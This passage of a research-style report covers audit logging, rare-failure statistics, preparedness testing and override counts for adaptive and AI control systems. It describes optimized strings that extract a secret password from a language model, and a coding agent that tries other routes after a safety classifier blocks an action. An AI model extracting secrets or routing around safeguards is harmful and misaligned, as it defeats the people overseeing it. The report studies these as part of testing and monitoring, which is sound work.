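An operator can reduce the risk of losing data by keeping a second record with its own power supply, clock and storage. The operator can also set the log to add a short "still running" entry every minute. If a power cut stops the log for an hour, the missing entries would reveal the gap, though not what the controller did during it. The report should list that hour as unknown rather than as an hour without actions.

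Sharma and Shah propose a stricter safeguard, in which the system normally refuses to take actions with side effects while the log is unavailable. This keeps the log complete but can interrupt service. It suits an AI agent that sends emails, but a waterworks that stopped adding chlorine whenever its log failed could send out unsafe water. For the waterworks, a fixed dose and a separate local recorder would be safer.

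### The ZTGuard experiment

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, measured audit completeness in a simulated security system. When an AI model recommends a change, such as blocking a device from a network, their program ZTGuard checks who is asking, what the evidence is and whether the rules permit the change. The system has three states: Monitor, Alert and Enforce. If a change goes wrong, ZTGuard tries to restore the previous state within 60 seconds.

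The researchers wrote 36 scenarios and ran each one twice with the same inputs, once with ZTGuard and once with a script imitating a cautious, hasty or ordinary human operator. No people took part, and the firewalls were simulated. An audit record had seven fields: the time, the actor, the policy, the state before, the state after, a pointer to the evidence, and the outcome. No field recorded the version of the model that made the recommendation.

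The study scored each run on four components from 0 to 1 and averaged them with equal weights:

| Average score | Scripted operator | ZTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Audit-chain completeness | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Reliable rollback | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Composite | 0.720 | 0.972 |

The two completeness scores, 0.797 and 0.972, come from different rules. Agbedo and Qu scored only the last record in each ZTGuard run, but averaged over all the entries for the scripted operator. Some of their tests for whether a field was present also differed. A run with two entries, the first with four of the seven fields and the second with all seven, would score 1 under ZTGuard's rule and 0.79 under the operator's. The scoring could therefore account for some or all of the gap. Agbedo and Qu acknowledge the problem. They later revised parts of ZTGuard's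 traceability rule, in one case to match the operator's, and no result changed, but they did not align the completeness rules.

ZTGuard scored 0.972 because it kept a full final record in 35 of 36 scenarios. It kept none in scenario S-024, where an unauthenticated user tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. ZTGuard correctly refused but did not write an audit entry. Sharma and Shah's definition would not count this as a missing record, because the refusal had no side effects, but the omission would break their separate rule on logging denials. The researchers found the gap because they had staged the attempt themselves. An operator reading only ZTGuard's log would not have known about it.

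The composite score hides much of this. S-024 left no record but had a composite score of 0.25. It scored zero for traceability, accountability and completeness, but 1 for rollback because there was nothing to roll back. The three zeros come from one missing entry, so the composite counts the same fault three times.

The rollback scores have a similar problem. Only four scenarios in each condition produced a timed rollback. ZTGuard finished three of the four within 60 seconds, and the scripted operator finished one. Because every scenario that needed no rollback scored 1, the scripted operator's 25% success rate became an average of 0.917. ZTGuard's late rollback, in scenario S-036, took about two minutes because the simulated firewall responded slowly.

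The researchers also recalculated the results with 286 sets of weights. ZTGuard scored higher with every set, by 0.056 to 0.500, so the choice of equal weights does not explain its lead, but the scoring rules still differ. ZTGuard kept its log in memory, so the experiment did not test whether records would survive a crash. The missing entry in S-024 is the most useful result for an operator because it identifies a specific fault that a programmer can fix.

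### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted a rule in July 2012 requiring the database and approved the plan for it in November 2016. Brokers and exchanges submit a record for each step in an order's life, so regulators can follow the order from one firm to another.

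Its operator publishes monthly error rates for the firms that report to it. The April issue of FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives the rates for March, FINRA CAT's July issue gives June's, and FINRA CAT's August issue gives July's:

| Month in 2026 | Shares | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

The monthly rates vary a lot, and the daily rates vary more. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) lists daily counts for the 19 trading days from 13 February to 12 March. Two of those days, 17 and 18 February, account for 67% of the errors in share records. Over the whole period, 88% of the errors were late records. On 17 February, 648 million of 84 billion records arrived late, compared with fewer than half a million on 19 February. A monthly rate can therefore depend mostly on one or two bad days,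 much as a year's average recovery time can depend on a few long incidents.

FINRA CAT also separates late records from rejected ones and from those that fail to link to a related record. It calculates most of the rates the day after the trade and again on the fifth day, after firms have had time to correct errors. For options on 2 March, 1.65% of the links for orders sent from one firm to another failed at first, and 0.13% failed after corrections. A regulator investigating the next morning would have had a less complete record than one who waited a week, so a completeness figure should include the date it was measured.

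The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of records processed, so it leaves out orders that nobody reported. The links between firms' reports catch some omissions. If one broker reports sending an order and another never reports receiving it, the link fails. But an order that stays within one firm may have no matching report from another firm. *Consolidated Audit Trail*, guidance from the brokers' regulator FINRA, therefore lists comparing CAT submissions with the firm's order and trade records as an effective practice. It also recommends checking the reporting portal every day, whatever the error rate.

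### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems are those with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and those in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

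Article 12 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and detect a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The log of an adaptive control system must therefore allow people to distinguish planned adaptation from a change that needs a new assessment. That will be difficult unless the entries identify the parameters in use.

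Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't specify which fields other systems must log, and it sets no minimum completeness for any system. A provider could install a suitable logging function and still not know what share of actions it captures.

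Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, covers choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a continually updated timeline, shows that by October the only finished European standard for the Act's high-risk rules was one on quality management. The new dates do not depend on the standards, as Legal 500 points out, so providers may have to design their logs before the standards are ready.

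### Objections to complete records

Complete records can be expensive. CAT LLC (2026), the company behind the Consolidated Audit Trail, had a net deficit of $484 million at the end of 2024, down from $630 million a year earlier. These accumulated shortfalls give an idea of the scale, but not the system's annual cost. Most control systems need to spend far less. If the waterworks stores 2 kilobytes for each of its 40 daily dose changes, a year's records take up about 29 megabytes. Saved parameters and sensor readings cost more to store, so an operator should decide how far back an investigator would need to go.

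Volume is a stronger objection to keeping full records when systems act very quickly. FINRA CAT processed between 53 and 107 billion share records a day in early 2026. At 80 billion records, even July's error rate of 0.0904% would mean 72 million errors a day, too many for people to inspect, so software has to check the records and group the errors by cause. An operator can also keep full records of consequential actions and a random sample of routine ones. If the log keeps one routine check in 100, each recorded check represents 100, and the other 99 should not count as missing. The sampling has to be random, because a log that drops entries whenever it is busy will lose the periods investigators most need.

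A detailed log can harm people's privacy. The Consolidated Audit Trail has a database of customers, which critics saw as a target for hackers. Its operator is now removing names, addresses and years of birth. According to FINRA CAT, it stopped processing those fields in July and, from 7 December 2026, is due to reject any submission that contains them. The records still count as complete under the new rules because those fields are no longer required. Anyone comparing completeness before and after such a change should apply the same list of fields to both periods.

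Operators can often protect privacy without losing the record of an action. A log entry can hold a code for a person and a pointer to evidence stored separately under tighter access rules. When the evidence must be deleted, Sharma and Shah recommend keeping proof of the deletion. An investigator could then tell lawful deletion from a missing record, but could no longer check whether the original decision was justified. Operators therefore have to consider both privacy and the need to review decisions when they set the retention period.

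The objection that nobody reads the records is often correct. The false murder tip described earlier was in a police website's records for 81 days before anyone there knew what it was. A complete log can shorten such a delay only if a person or program examines it.

An operator can test whether records are usable by picking logged actions at random and asking someone who was not involved to explain each one from the log alone. Sharma and Shah include a similar exercise, reconstructing actions and decisions after an incident, among their proposed benchmarks. If the person can explain 41 of 50 actions, about 82% of the log's entries are usable, even if software finds every field filled. The sample can only include logged actions, so the operator should multiply the result by the estimated share of actions in the log. If the log contains 95% of actions, about 78% of all actions have a usable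 record.

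## Tail-event preparedness: bounding rare failures and testing the response

Even a complete log covers only past events, and tail events are so rare that years of records may not contain one. Operators need to estimate how likely such an event is and, separately, how the system will respond if it happens. A waterworks beside a river may flood every spring and still keep its water safe, while one on a hill may have no plan for a rare flood.

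### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown chance of failure, p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any larger p would make the clean record even less likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.00\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

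The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 100 trials it gives 3%, compared with an exact bound of 2.95%.

The chlorine controller at the waterworks described earlier changes the dose 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year. After a year without a dangerous overdose, the upper bound on the overdose rate is about one in 4,900 changes. At that rate the controller would average three overdoses a year, so one year without an overdose does not rule out a poor system.

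In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

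Good fleets will often fail this test:

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| A tenth | 74% |

A death during the test therefore raises the distance required, but does not prove that the fleet is worse than human drivers. By the same statistics, a fleet with one death needs 435 million miles, and one with ten needs about 1.56 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a criterion for zero to ten fatal crashes, and objects that earlier estimates, including RAND's, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small counts. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula, so the objection does not affect them. Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation to calculate how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The answer was 8.8 billion miles,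 with 96 expected deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be good.

The event definition also changes the target. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets a target of 291 million miles. Counting crashes fits the formula better, because two deaths in one crash are not independent events.

Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that 50 million of those miles came in the last three months. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 17 months, but 8.8 billion would take 44 years.

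According to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while its benchmark for human drivers predicts about 58. The upper bound for three observed events is 7.75, so chance cannot explain the gap. Waymo calculated the benchmark itself, and its count omits crashes without a police report, but neither seems likely to explain a difference this large. Measuring a more common outcome can thus reveal a clear difference years before deaths alone would. It is only a proxy, because the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between robotaxis and human drivers.

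### When the failure rate changes

In 2016 an engineer on a system-safety mailing list read RAND's graph as showing that comparing crash rates would take only a million miles, or 100 cars driving for a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A million miles in dry weather would provide little evidence about crash rates in snow.

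Changes in the system itself cause a similar problem. If the chance of failure varies from trial to trial, the chance of a clean record is close to

$$e^{-(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n)}$$

so 3/n still bounds the average chance over the trials observed, but not the chance in the next one. Suppose a controller completes 1,000 trials without a failure and changed its parameters after the 900th. The bound on the average is 0.3%. The record is equally consistent with no risk before the change and a 3% risk in every trial since.

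The cautious approach is to restart the count after each change. The bound for a controller that updates once a day and makes 40 decisions between updates would then never fall below about 7%. An operator can keep a longer record if the design holds the parameters within a fixed range and the earlier trials covered that range. Otherwise the operator needs evidence other than an absence of failures.

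### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, uses near misses as that evidence. An analyst picks a high threshold u and studies how far observations go beyond it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough:

$$P(X>u+y)\approx\zeta\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

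Here ζ is the share of observations above the threshold, σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ makes extreme values more common, and a negative ξ gives them an upper limit.

Suppose the waterworks has 1,000 daily peaks of chlorine. Fifty of them exceed 2 milligrams per litre, by 0.3 on average, and none has reached 4. Three fits with the same average excess give very different forecasts:

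| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Average wait for a day above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.36 | It never happens; the ceiling is 3.8 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 43 years |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 7 years |

With only 50 excesses, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about ±0.28, so the data cannot rule out any of the three. The operator should report the range. A lower threshold would supply more data but would include ordinary days, which may be of little use for estimating extreme ones. High readings also cluster, and three from one heatwave provide less information than three from separate months.

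The forecast also depends on conditions staying the same. If hotter summers double σ from 0.30 to 0.60, the 43-year wait in the middle row falls to about 18 months, even if the share of days above the threshold does not change. With an adaptive controller, the near misses may come from versions that no longer run. The controller may also learn to prevent the moderate excesses that supply the data without getting better at preventing the severe ones.

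### Value at Risk and its tests

Banks summarise the tail of their trading losses with two numbers. The one-day 99% Value at Risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on 1% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst days:

$$P(L>\text{VaR}_{99\%})=0.01\qquad \text{ES}_{99\%}=E[\,L\mid L>\text{VaR}_{99\%}\,]$$

For the waterworks, with chlorine in place of losses, the Value at Risk is 2.50, 2.48 and 2.46 milligrams per litre in the three fits, so it falls slightly as the tail gets more dangerous. Expected shortfall correctly rises, but only from 2.71 to 2.78 and 2.87. Both measures describe a bad day in an ordinary year, so neither shows how large the difference is between 43 years and 7.

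Regulators test a bank's Value at Risk estimates by counting exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the estimate. Under the international Basel rules, the count covers about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow and ten or more in the red. Banks outside the green zone have to hold more capital.

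The test is weak because exceptions are few. An accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a model whose limit fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, has a 44% chance of staying in it. A loss just over the limit also counts the same as one ten times as large, and four exceptions in one week count the same as four spread over a year. Analysts can check separately for clusters of exceptions, which suggest that the model reacts too slowly to changes.

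The current Basel standards base capital on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which accounts for the size of losses. They still test models by counting exceptions to Value at Risk, because an average over about six bad days a year is hard to verify.

Changing conditions can make a limit obsolete quickly. If losses are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles, they exceed the old 99% limit on 12% of days, or about 31 trading days a year. The fifth exception arrives after about 41 trading days on average, so counting exceptions can also detect drift, though slowly. Refitting the model to recent data restores the right number of exceptions, but a short data window soon excludes the last crisis.

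### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

Developers of AI models face the same problem when they test a model on a hundred tasks and then release it to handle thousands. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, study a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Testers give each test task a risk score, such as a transformed probability that the model does something forbidden.
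2. They take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of all tasks that would score at least as high. For the i-th highest of M scores, that share is i/(M + 1).
3. They plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of tasks the model will face after release.

A straight line on this plot represents an exponential tail (ξ = 0). The result is the score that one task in n should reach. The worst of n tasks exceeds this score about 63% of the time, so the score is not a ceiling.

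Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method usually overestimates the worst score, which errs on the safe side. It can dangerously underestimate that score when the test set lacks a rare kind of task on which the model does very badly. They designed two experiments to test that case.

In one example, a small neural network steers through a grid to a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 are full of them. A test set of about 100 layouts has an 86% chance of containing no dangerous ones, while a deployment of about 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

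In the other, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters is given a secret password, and users try to extract it. Most attempts are hand-written tricks, but a few are strings that a program has optimised to make the model reveal it. In a simplified illustration with one password, the worst attempt was forecast to have a 35% chance of succeeding, but its true chance was 93%.

The researchers address this by training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. They split a pool of tasks at random into a small set for fitting the line and a large set for checking it, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. Without a safeguard, this training can make a model predictable by making it worse. In the same illustration, the forecast rose to 97.8% and the true figure to 98.3%. The full method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise the risk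 on a task.

With that restriction, the squared error of the password forecasts fell about 60-fold, so the typical error fell nearly eightfold. Training the model directly against leaks reduced the squared error less than 20-fold, with or without a correction to its forecasts. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but direct training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations more than 100 times as much. On the grid, direct training improved the forecasts 15-fold and the new method 14-fold. The new method did better only after a further correction, with a 52-fold improvement against 26-fold for direct training.

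The training pools contained examples of the rare dangerous tasks. The method therefore helps with failures developers can already produce, but the experiments do not show that it would help with failures nobody has thought of. Both kinds of rare task were also artificial, and the models were small.

Importance sampling is the main alternative to extrapolation. A tester samples dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose floods affect one day in 1,000, and the waterworks simulates 5,000 flooded days and 5,000 dry ones. If the controller fails on 100 of the flooded days and none of the dry ones, its estimated failure rate is 2% in floods and 0.002% overall. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows which conditions cause failures.

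*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating risk from a model's internal structure without having to find a bad input. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active one time in 100, independently, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If some unusual input switches all the features on together one time in a million, the true risk is 10³⁴ times higher. The centre reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

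### Scoring the response

Since the likelihood of a tail event may stay uncertain by a factor of ten or more, the operator also needs to test what happens when one arrives. The test needs a catalogue of scenarios, fixed in advance, with a pass condition for each: the system stays within its limits, or reaches a safe state within a stated time. A simple preparedness score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

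where sᵢ is the share of runs of scenario i that the system passes, and wᵢ is the scenario's weight. The weights can decide the result, as in this invented test of the waterworks:

| Scenario | Result | Weight by likelihood | Weight by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads low | Stays within limits | 4 | 1 |
| Power cut | Reaches a safe state | 3 | 2 |
| Two sensors fail together | Exceeds the limit | 2 | 3 |
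| Flood pollutes the source | Exceeds the limit | 1 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **70%** | **30%** |

Weighting each scenario by its likelihood times its harm gives 50%. This is the most defensible weight because it represents expected harm, although both factors are usually rough guesses. The operator should set the weights before the test and publish the result for every scenario, since "fails when two sensors fail together" is more useful to an engineer than any of the three percentages.

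A system that scores 100% on a catalogue of 50 scenarios may still fail in the next tail event. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 6% only if the scenarios were a random sample of future events, but experts choose them by judgement. An adaptive system may also learn from the test, so testers should restore its parameters after each run to keep earlier runs from affecting later results.

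### Safety functions, reactors and banks

Industrial safety engineers use a narrower measure, the probability of failure on demand. It is the chance that a standby safety function, such as an emergency shut-off valve, does not work when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for functions needed no more than once a year. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper limit of each level:

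| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

Observing 3,000 emergencies would take 3,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability of failure from component data. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, the chance that it has failed by time t after a test is about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. A valve that develops one hidden fault per 100 years and is tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.005, which is within level 2. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0004, which is within level 3 by this figure alone.

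The calculation suits valves because they wear in a predictable way. A learned controller's response can change with one update, and no one can predict how from component data. For the three highest levels, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against software that reconfigures itself while running. A common solution is to leave the adaptive controller outside the safety function and put a simple, fixed safeguard around it. The calculation still works for that safeguard.

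Nuclear engineers extend the calculation to whole accidents in probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every later defence fails. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in 1% of such cases, and in 10% of those cases staff don't restore power in time. The frequency of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or once in 20,000 years. US regulators use a benchmark of once in 10,000 years for all routes together.

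A second possible route to core damage is a flood that happens once in 1,000 years, cuts the outside power and disables every generator. If staff again fail in 10% of cases, this route leads to core damage once in 10,000 years, twice as often as the first. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators in this way. A risk assessment can handle such a shared cause very well, but only if someone includes it.

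In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a severe recession, and the bank or the regulator calculates how much capital the bank would have left. In the US Federal Reserve's 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The combined capital ratio of the 22 banks fell from 13.4% to a low of 11.6%, against a minimum of 4.5%. The result measures how far the banks would be from failure in one chosen scenario, which gives a supervisor more information than a pass would, but it doesn't measure how likely that scenario is.

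### Enlarging a fault until the controller fails

A test of flight controllers for NASA also measures a distance, but it lets the scenario grow until something breaks. Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, simulated a large transport aircraft with a conventional controller, then with an adaptive one added. They chose a fault and a manoeuvre, and increased the fault until the aircraft broke one of its requirements. These limited the load on the structure and the cumulative error in following commands, and required the aircraft to settle afterwards. The margin is the distance between the normal value of the faulty quantity, p̄, and the nearest value that breaks a requirement, p̃:

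$$\rho=|\tilde{p}-\bar{p}|$$

The aircraft could tolerate a 33% loss of effectiveness in both elevators, the surfaces that control pitch, with the conventional controller and a 42% loss with the adaptive one. Both controllers would have passed a pass-or-fail test at 30% and failed one at 50%, so neither test would have shown the difference.

| Fault | Change in margin with adaptation |
|---|---|
| Sudden change in the angle of the wing to the airflow | +4% |
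| Centre of gravity moves forward or back | +11% |
| Centre of gravity moves sideways | +133% |
| Both ailerons weaken | +64% |
| Both elevators weaken | +27% |
| One aileron weakens | +47% |
| One engine weakens | +71% |
| An elevator locks in place for a time | +89% |
| Delay in all control signals | −14% |

Adaptation improved eight of the nine margins but reduced the ninth, tolerance for delay, which an average over all nine would hide. The earlier tests of adaptive gain showed the same weakness.

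Each test changed only one thing. Matsutani and colleagues warn that a combination of small faults may cause failure even when each fault is well within its own margin. They simulated one combination, with weaker control surfaces, a shifted centre of gravity and a small initial upset. The aircraft lost stability under the conventional controller and flew well under the adaptive one. That run gives little evidence about combined effects, because the aileron loss and the sideways shift in the centre of gravity each already exceeded the conventional controller's margins for a turn.

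A margin also links response testing to the bounding of rare failures. If tests show that the waterworks controller can handle muddy water up to a certain level, a threshold-exceedance model of the river can estimate how often the water will be muddier than that. This gives an estimate of failures per year, which a pass rate can't provide, though the estimate is subject to the model's uncertainty.

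### The scenario that nobody listed

All of these tests depend on a list of scenarios that somebody wrote. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose steeply and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the main scenario in the 2022 test would have helped little anyway, because it kept short-term rates near zero.

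Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant built around language models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, yet in eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while all the automatic indicators stayed green. In one, a faulty character caused an error, the error messages ended up in a file meant for news, and a language model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

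For the first 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the checks that existed beforehand could have caught the problem:

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 |
| It came from a dimension that no check had considered | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would block at least half of that class | 13 |

The zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents. A problem that the checks caught early never became a silent incident, so it could not enter the sample. To calculate a prevention rate, Wu would also need to count the problems the checks stopped. The 12 is more informative because it means the checks usually missed problems because a category was missing, not because a check was badly written. More checks of the existing kinds would therefore not have helped much.

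Wu runs the system and classified the incidents with the help of an AI model, without independent reviewers. Most of the incidents were far less serious than a tail event. But the system has an unusually large set of checks, and there is little reason to expect a smaller set elsewhere to be more complete.

Operators can estimate how incomplete their own catalogue is. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind close to

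$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of incidents}}$$

If the waterworks has had 20 incidents and 8 were each the only one of their kind, about 40% of future incidents will be of a new kind. This estimate assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, so the true share is likely to be higher when operations are changing. It also depends on how finely the operator divides incidents into kinds.

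### Three ways to widen the catalogue

Past incidents are the easiest source of new scenarios. Wu's experience suggests that each should lead to an automatic check for the whole class of fault. Two days after one missing line of code was fixed, the same mistake reappeared in eight other programs, because the lesson had been applied only in the first repair. No fault recurred after Wu wrote a check that scanned the whole system for its class, though eight weeks is a short time to look for recurrences.

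Replays can make a system look better prepared than it is. Wu staged 16 sabotage scenarios, ten from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system failed some at first and passed all 16 after further checks were added for the blind spots, but by then the scenarios had been used to improve the defences. To get an unbiased score, an operator has to keep some scenarios from the people who build the defences, just as developers hold out test data.

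Programs can generate scenarios that no person would write. They can vary the size and timing of each fault, or search for the inputs that do the most harm, as in the password experiment. Combinations soon become too numerous to test in full. Twenty single faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A program can sample from these at random, and the rule of three then applies to the sampled population. It still cannot include faults that are missing from its list, such as a flood in a simulator that has no river.

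The third approach is to practise responses that work whatever the cause. Closing the outlet protects the waterworks' customers from a bad sensor, a bad update or an intruder. If staff trigger the closure without warning once a week for a year and it works all 52 times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.6%. This bound applies to emergencies that resemble the drills, so some drills should take place at night, under heavy load or during a power cut.

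Such a drill tests the closure but not the alarm that should trigger it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which advises the US Air Force, recommends making an AI model fail on purpose to test whether the monitor detects the failure. Wu similarly tried to make each new check fail, and one still passed. The investigation that followed found that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

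Alarms can also share a weakness with the system they monitor. When the assistant's message gateway went down for nine hours, a quiet-hours filter silenced both alert channels, a monitoring program logged warnings without sending them, and a restart script reported success without checking. A drill that switched off the gateway at night would have exposed all three faults, even if no one had predicted why the gateway might fail.

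General responses such as shutting down are not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a waterworks that keeps its outlet closed will eventually leave a hospital without water. Such systems need a safe state that keeps them running in a reduced way, such as a fixed chlorine dose or a simple backup controller, and that state needs its own time limit and tests. If the plan relies on a person taking over, the drill has to include that person, because people who rarely intervene may be slow to do so in an emergency.

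## Override frequency: what a count of human interventions means

Override frequency measures how often people, or an independent safeguard, take over from a system in ordinary operation, whereas a drill tests whether people can do so in an emergency. A falling count may mean that the system is improving or that people have stopped checking it.

### Four events that a count may combine

Suppose the waterworks described earlier reports 60 overrides in a month. That total could include any of four events:

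| Event | Example at the waterworks | Suitable denominator |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops the system | An operator switches off the controller and sets the dose by hand | Hours of automatic control |
| A person rejects the system's advice | The controller suggests a higher dose and the operator keeps the old one | Suggestions shown |
| An automatic safeguard stops the system | A fixed limiter blocks a dose above the maximum | Dose commands |
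| The system asks for help | The controller pauses because two sensors disagree | Decisions |

Each type of event needs its own count. If 50 of the 60 are limiter blocks, the controller keeps choosing dangerous doses, but if 50 are requests for help, it may be working as designed. A request for help is not strictly an override, because the system has not chosen an action for anyone to replace, but it takes up the operator's time and belongs in the report. Vehicle disengagements, which either the driver or the system can start, and reactor scrams (emergency shutdowns), which can be manual or automatic, also need separate counts.

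One problem can also produce several events in the log. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks actions in Claude Code, a program in which the company's language model writes and runs software. The classifier blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the model then usually tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The log could therefore record a single bad idea as three blocks by the classifier and a rejection by the user.

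Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If a developer rejects a command and then four variations of it, a simple count shows five overrides for one disagreement. The count also leaves out the limits practitioners set in advance and the reviews they do afterwards. A new rule that keeps an agent away from a database will lower the count, even though it gives people more control.

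### Choosing the denominator

Researchers have studied overrides extensively in electronic prescribing. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. In one set of outpatient practices, doctors placed 2,004,069 medication orders, saw 157,483 alerts and overrode 82,889 of them. The overrides amount to 53% of alerts but only 4% of orders.

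The rate per alert measures how often doctors reject the software's advice when they get it, and the rate per order measures how often overrides occur in everyday prescribing. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the practices add a new kind of warning that produces 150,000 more alerts, and doctors override 40% of those. The rate per alert falls from 53% to 46%, which looks like an improvement, but the rate per order rises from 4% to 7%.

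### Why a low rate is ambiguous

A low override count may mean that the system's decisions are good, that people are not checking them, or that people have no practical chance to step in.

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it usually works. Alert fatigue develops when people get so many warnings or requests, most of them irrelevant, that they stop considering each one. Alert fatigue can raise or lower an override rate. The rate rises when a doctor dismisses a drug alert without considering it, and falls when a developer approves an agent's request the same way.

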